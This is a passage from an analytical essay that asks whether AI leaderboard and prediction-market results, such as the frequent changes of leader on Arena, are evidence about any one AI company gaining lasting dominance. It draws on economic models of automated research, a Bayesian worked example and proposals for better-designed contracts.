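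Epoch AI describes three ways for a developer with less computing power to keep up: finding better algorithms and data than its richer rivals, reproducing their innovations, or training on the output of their models. The last two are forms of copying and keep the gap small, but only better algorithms and data give the developer a chance of overtaking the leader.

Changes of leader require several companies that can afford original research at the largest scale, and at least five currently can: Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. A company that falls behind has a strong reason to spend more, since a breakthrough would win customers from every company ahead of it. Meanwhile, the leader has to use some of its chips to serve the customers its success attracts, which leaves fewer for training its next model.

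History gives some support to this view. *Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that Britain's monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors both faded as others copied and improved the technology. But the essay also argues that rivals can catch up in capability without catching up economically. A company whose models are no better than its rivals' could still earn far more because it has more chips, customers and money to reinvest, and leaderboards would not show this advantage.

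### What a change in first place can hide

Most Arena users don't ask research questions, so close scores are good evidence that the companies' chatbots are similar overall, but weaker evidence that the chatbots are similarly good at AI research.

Unreleased models are a bigger gap in the evidence. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) describes how little outsiders know about companies' work on self-improving AI. A company pulling far ahead might keep its best system for its own researchers and release a weaker one, or release its best system late. Its public rank could then fall while its real lead grew. If that happened, the monthly results would show another change of leader, and someone relying on them would lower the probability of dominance when they should raise it.

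A leader can also lose first place for reasons unrelated to competition, such as export controls like those that forced Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously* that several heads of AI companies called in September for a slowdown. If only the leader paused and a rival overtook it, that would not prove that the rival could have caught up without the pause. The leader might also stay first for a year or more without being dominant if every company paused together.

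### If AI does the research

The most serious objection to the extrapolation is that the process behind the monthly results may change. Today people do most of the work that decides which company leads. If AI systems did that work, a better model could help its developer build the next one faster, and small leads might grow.

The general idea is much older than these markets. Nick Bostrom argued in 2014 that one project could gain enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination", and Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a decisive advantage was possible even with gradual progress. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the RAND report behind the essay of the same name, turned the question into an economic model with a leader and a follower. The key equation describes the gap in AI quality between them:

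Yearly change in the quality gap = φ + λ × (quality gap) + β × (gap in AI use)

Here φ is the leader's initial head start, which fades after a set time, and β measures how much the leader learns from using AI more widely. The gaps are on a logarithmic scale. The most important number is λ. If λ is −0.25 and nothing else affects the quality gap, the gap halves every 2.8 years. If λ is +0.5, the gap doubles every 1.4 years.

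Sytsma's estimate of how high λ could go depends on how much rivals can copy, which is where the disagreement lies. Progress in AI software has recently been equivalent to doubling the available computing power every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes this four times as fast, adding 3 × 1.4, or 4.2. The estimate counts half of that towards overall quality and assumes that the leader keeps a quarter of the benefit after rivals have copied what they can. This gives 4.2 × 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. If rivals could copy everything quickly, the speed-up would add nothing to λ, however fast AI research became.

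Sytsma ran thousands of simulations covering twenty years, drawing the unknown numbers at random from wide ranges. The gap eventually closed in only 20% to 24% of runs, whether the initial head start lasted three months or two years. A longer head start mainly made the outcome more extreme. When investment responded quickly, the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's rose from 46% with a three-month head start to 62% with a two-year one. λ was positive in 96% of the runs that reached this 100-fold gap.

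These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they aren't forecasts. The model also compares two economies, not two companies, and assumes that AI can replace all human labour. Ideas may spread faster between companies in the same country than between rival economies, because those companies share suppliers and hire each other's staff.

Frequent changes of leader in the monthly results are good evidence that leads fade now, when λ is probably negative, but poor evidence about what λ will be once AI does most of the research. Current leads last only a few months, but a three-month head start was enough to produce a 100-fold gap in many of the simulations.

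How close that change is remains unclear. Huamani and Ortutay reported that Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. About two weeks later, Google took first place on Arena from Anthropic. Having AI lead a quarter of its research was therefore not enough to keep Anthropic in front, although Google was presumably using AI in its research too.

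### Would one company get the benefit?

Faster progress doesn't have to favour the leader. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, distinguish three kinds of acceleration according to what AI automates. They describe their estimates as very rough:

| What AI automates | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would have power |
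|---|---|---|
| AI software research | About 50% | Possibly a single company |
| Software research and chip technology | About 75% | Chip suppliers in several countries as well |
| All of that and chip production | About 90% | Many companies and countries |

The most likely kind of acceleration is therefore the one that spreads power most widely. A software explosion would favor a single developer most because it needs only existing chips and better algorithms, but on these estimates its probability is no more than about 50%. It would also have to go far enough for the leading developer to pull well ahead. In one scenario that Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill find fairly plausible, it slows after effective computing power has grown roughly a thousandfold, which might give rivals time to catch up.

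Whitfill doubts that even self-improving software would keep the leading developer ahead. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A competitor could then use GPT-8 to train a better model and take the lead without paying for the earlier steps. OpenAI could forbid this, but Whitfill sees no clear argument that a ban would work, legally or technically.

This reply is strong if OpenAI sells access to GPT-8, but it fails if OpenAI keeps the model to itself, which Whitfill thinks is closer to what companies would probably do. A company that doesn't sell its best model gives up revenue it could spend on chips, and rivals may sell something almost as good. Whether secrecy is still worthwhile depends on how much the hidden model speeds up research.

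*Winner Takes All* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by listing feedback loops that help the leader and others that hold it back. The outcome depends on which are stronger. The essay describes a belief in the industry that one company will train a model about ten times better at writing code, use it to improve its own training system, and leave everyone else behind. The leader would always win if that were the only loop, but the essay counts at least three more that help the leader and four or five that hold it back. The monthly results show that the loops holding the leader back have been strong enough so far to prevent lasting dominance.

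### How far a forecaster should update

The right response to the monthly results depends on when someone expected dominance to begin. Take a forecaster who, in August 2025, gave a 10% chance that one developer would achieve lasting dominance within ten years. Half of that 10% was for a lead that already existed, and half for a lead that would begin later, after AI had automated research. The monthly rates below are assumptions chosen for illustration:

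| Possibility | Initial probability | Assumed chance of a change of leader each month |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting dominance | 90% | 15% |
| Dominance begins later | 5% | 15% until it begins |
| Dominance had already begun | 5% | 2% |

The last rate isn't zero because luck in the votes or a change in Arena's method could still put a rival first for a while. With a monthly rate p, the chance of exactly two changes in fourteen steps is 91p²(1 − p)¹². That is about 0.29 for a rate of 15% and 0.029 for a rate of 2%. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of dominance is

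(0.05 × 0.29 + 0.05 × 0.029) / (0.90 × 0.29 + 0.05 × 0.29 + 0.05 × 0.029) ≈ 6%

The forecast for lasting dominance falls from 10% to about 6%. The probability that dominance had already begun drops from 5% to about 0.5%, which accounts for the fall. The probability that it begins later rises very slightly, because the results were as likely in that case as with no dominance.

The size of the update therefore depends mostly on how the forecaster split the original 10%:

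| Share of the initial 10% for dominance that had already begun | New probability of dominance |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One fifth | 8% |
| Half | 6% |
| All | 1% |

Someone who thought in August 2025 that Google already had an unbeatable lead should have largely abandoned the idea, but changes of leader should barely affect the view of anyone persuaded by the argument about automated research. Evidence on how quickly rivals copy new methods would be more relevant to that view than another change of leader, because it helps show how much of the benefit a leader can keep.

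A forecaster could reasonably choose other numbers. If early automated research should already have lengthened leads, the later-dominance case should have a lower monthly rate of leader changes, and two changes would be slight evidence against it. But under any plausible choice of numbers, two changes are not enough to rule out dominance in the 2030s.

### Contracts that would say more about dominance

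The year-end contracts measure dominance poorly because a company can lose first place and regain it before the check. In March 2026, Anthropic was priced at 48% on Kalshi to be first in December, according to PredictMarketCap. If two companies have a one-in-seven chance of swapping first place each month, today's leader has a ½ + ½(5/7)⁹, or 52%, chance of being first nine months later. So if Google and Anthropic simply kept trading places, one would expect a price near 50% even if traders had no view on dominance.

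Platforms could write contracts on the features that distinguish dominance from an ordinary lead:

| Contract | Pays if | Results so far |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | A company leads every rival by at least 100 Arena points (about 64% of direct votes) | The lead was 8 points in March 2026 and 16 in November |
| Duration | The same company wins 24 monthly checks in a row | The longest run since August 2025 is eight |
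| Time lag | The best rival is at least 12 months behind | GPT-4 led for 352 days in 2023 and 2024 |
| Several rankings | One company is first for text, agents and general ability at once | No company qualified in November 2026 |

A margin contract is the easiest to add because Arena already publishes the scores. It should require the lead to exceed the margin of error, so that a new model with few votes can't trigger it by luck. Its main weakness is that Arena's scores may stay close even if one company's models are far better at hard problems.

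The time-lag contract has to specify which lag it measures. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader reached the follower's present level, from a forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. For example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has 155.1 points on Epoch AI's index. The best models passed that score on 5 February 2026, so in mid-June Google's backward-looking gap was a little over four months. Nobody could know its forward-looking gap until a Google model reached the leader's score of 161.3. A contract that has to pay on a fixed date should therefore use the backward-looking gap.

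A lead can be measured roughly in points instead of months. The best models have gained about 15 points a year on the index since April 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's deficit of 6.2 points equals about five months, and a twelve-month lead would be about 15 points. Because Epoch AI revises past scores, the contract would have to specify which version of the index to use.

Prices on a duration contract would be hard to interpret even with clear rules. The monthly results, averaged over the possible rates of leader change, imply a 5% chance of 24 more months without a change. At a price of 5 cents, betting against that outcome would earn about 2.6% a year, which is too little to attract many traders, as with Amazon's long-shot contract. The price might therefore stay at 5 cents even if everyone thought the chance was close to zero, unless the platform paid interest on the money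 it held.

The best test of the argument about automated research would be a conditional contract. It could take effect if a leading developer reported, by the end of 2028, that AI was leading at least 80% of its research. The contract would then pay if the company in first place at that time won the next twelve monthly checks. If no developer made such a report, every bet would be refunded. At the old rate of one change of leader in seven months, the company would have about a 16% chance of keeping first place, so a much higher price would mean that traders expected automation to make leads last longer. The contract would also need an outside auditor, because developers report these figures about themselves, as Anthropic did with its 26%.
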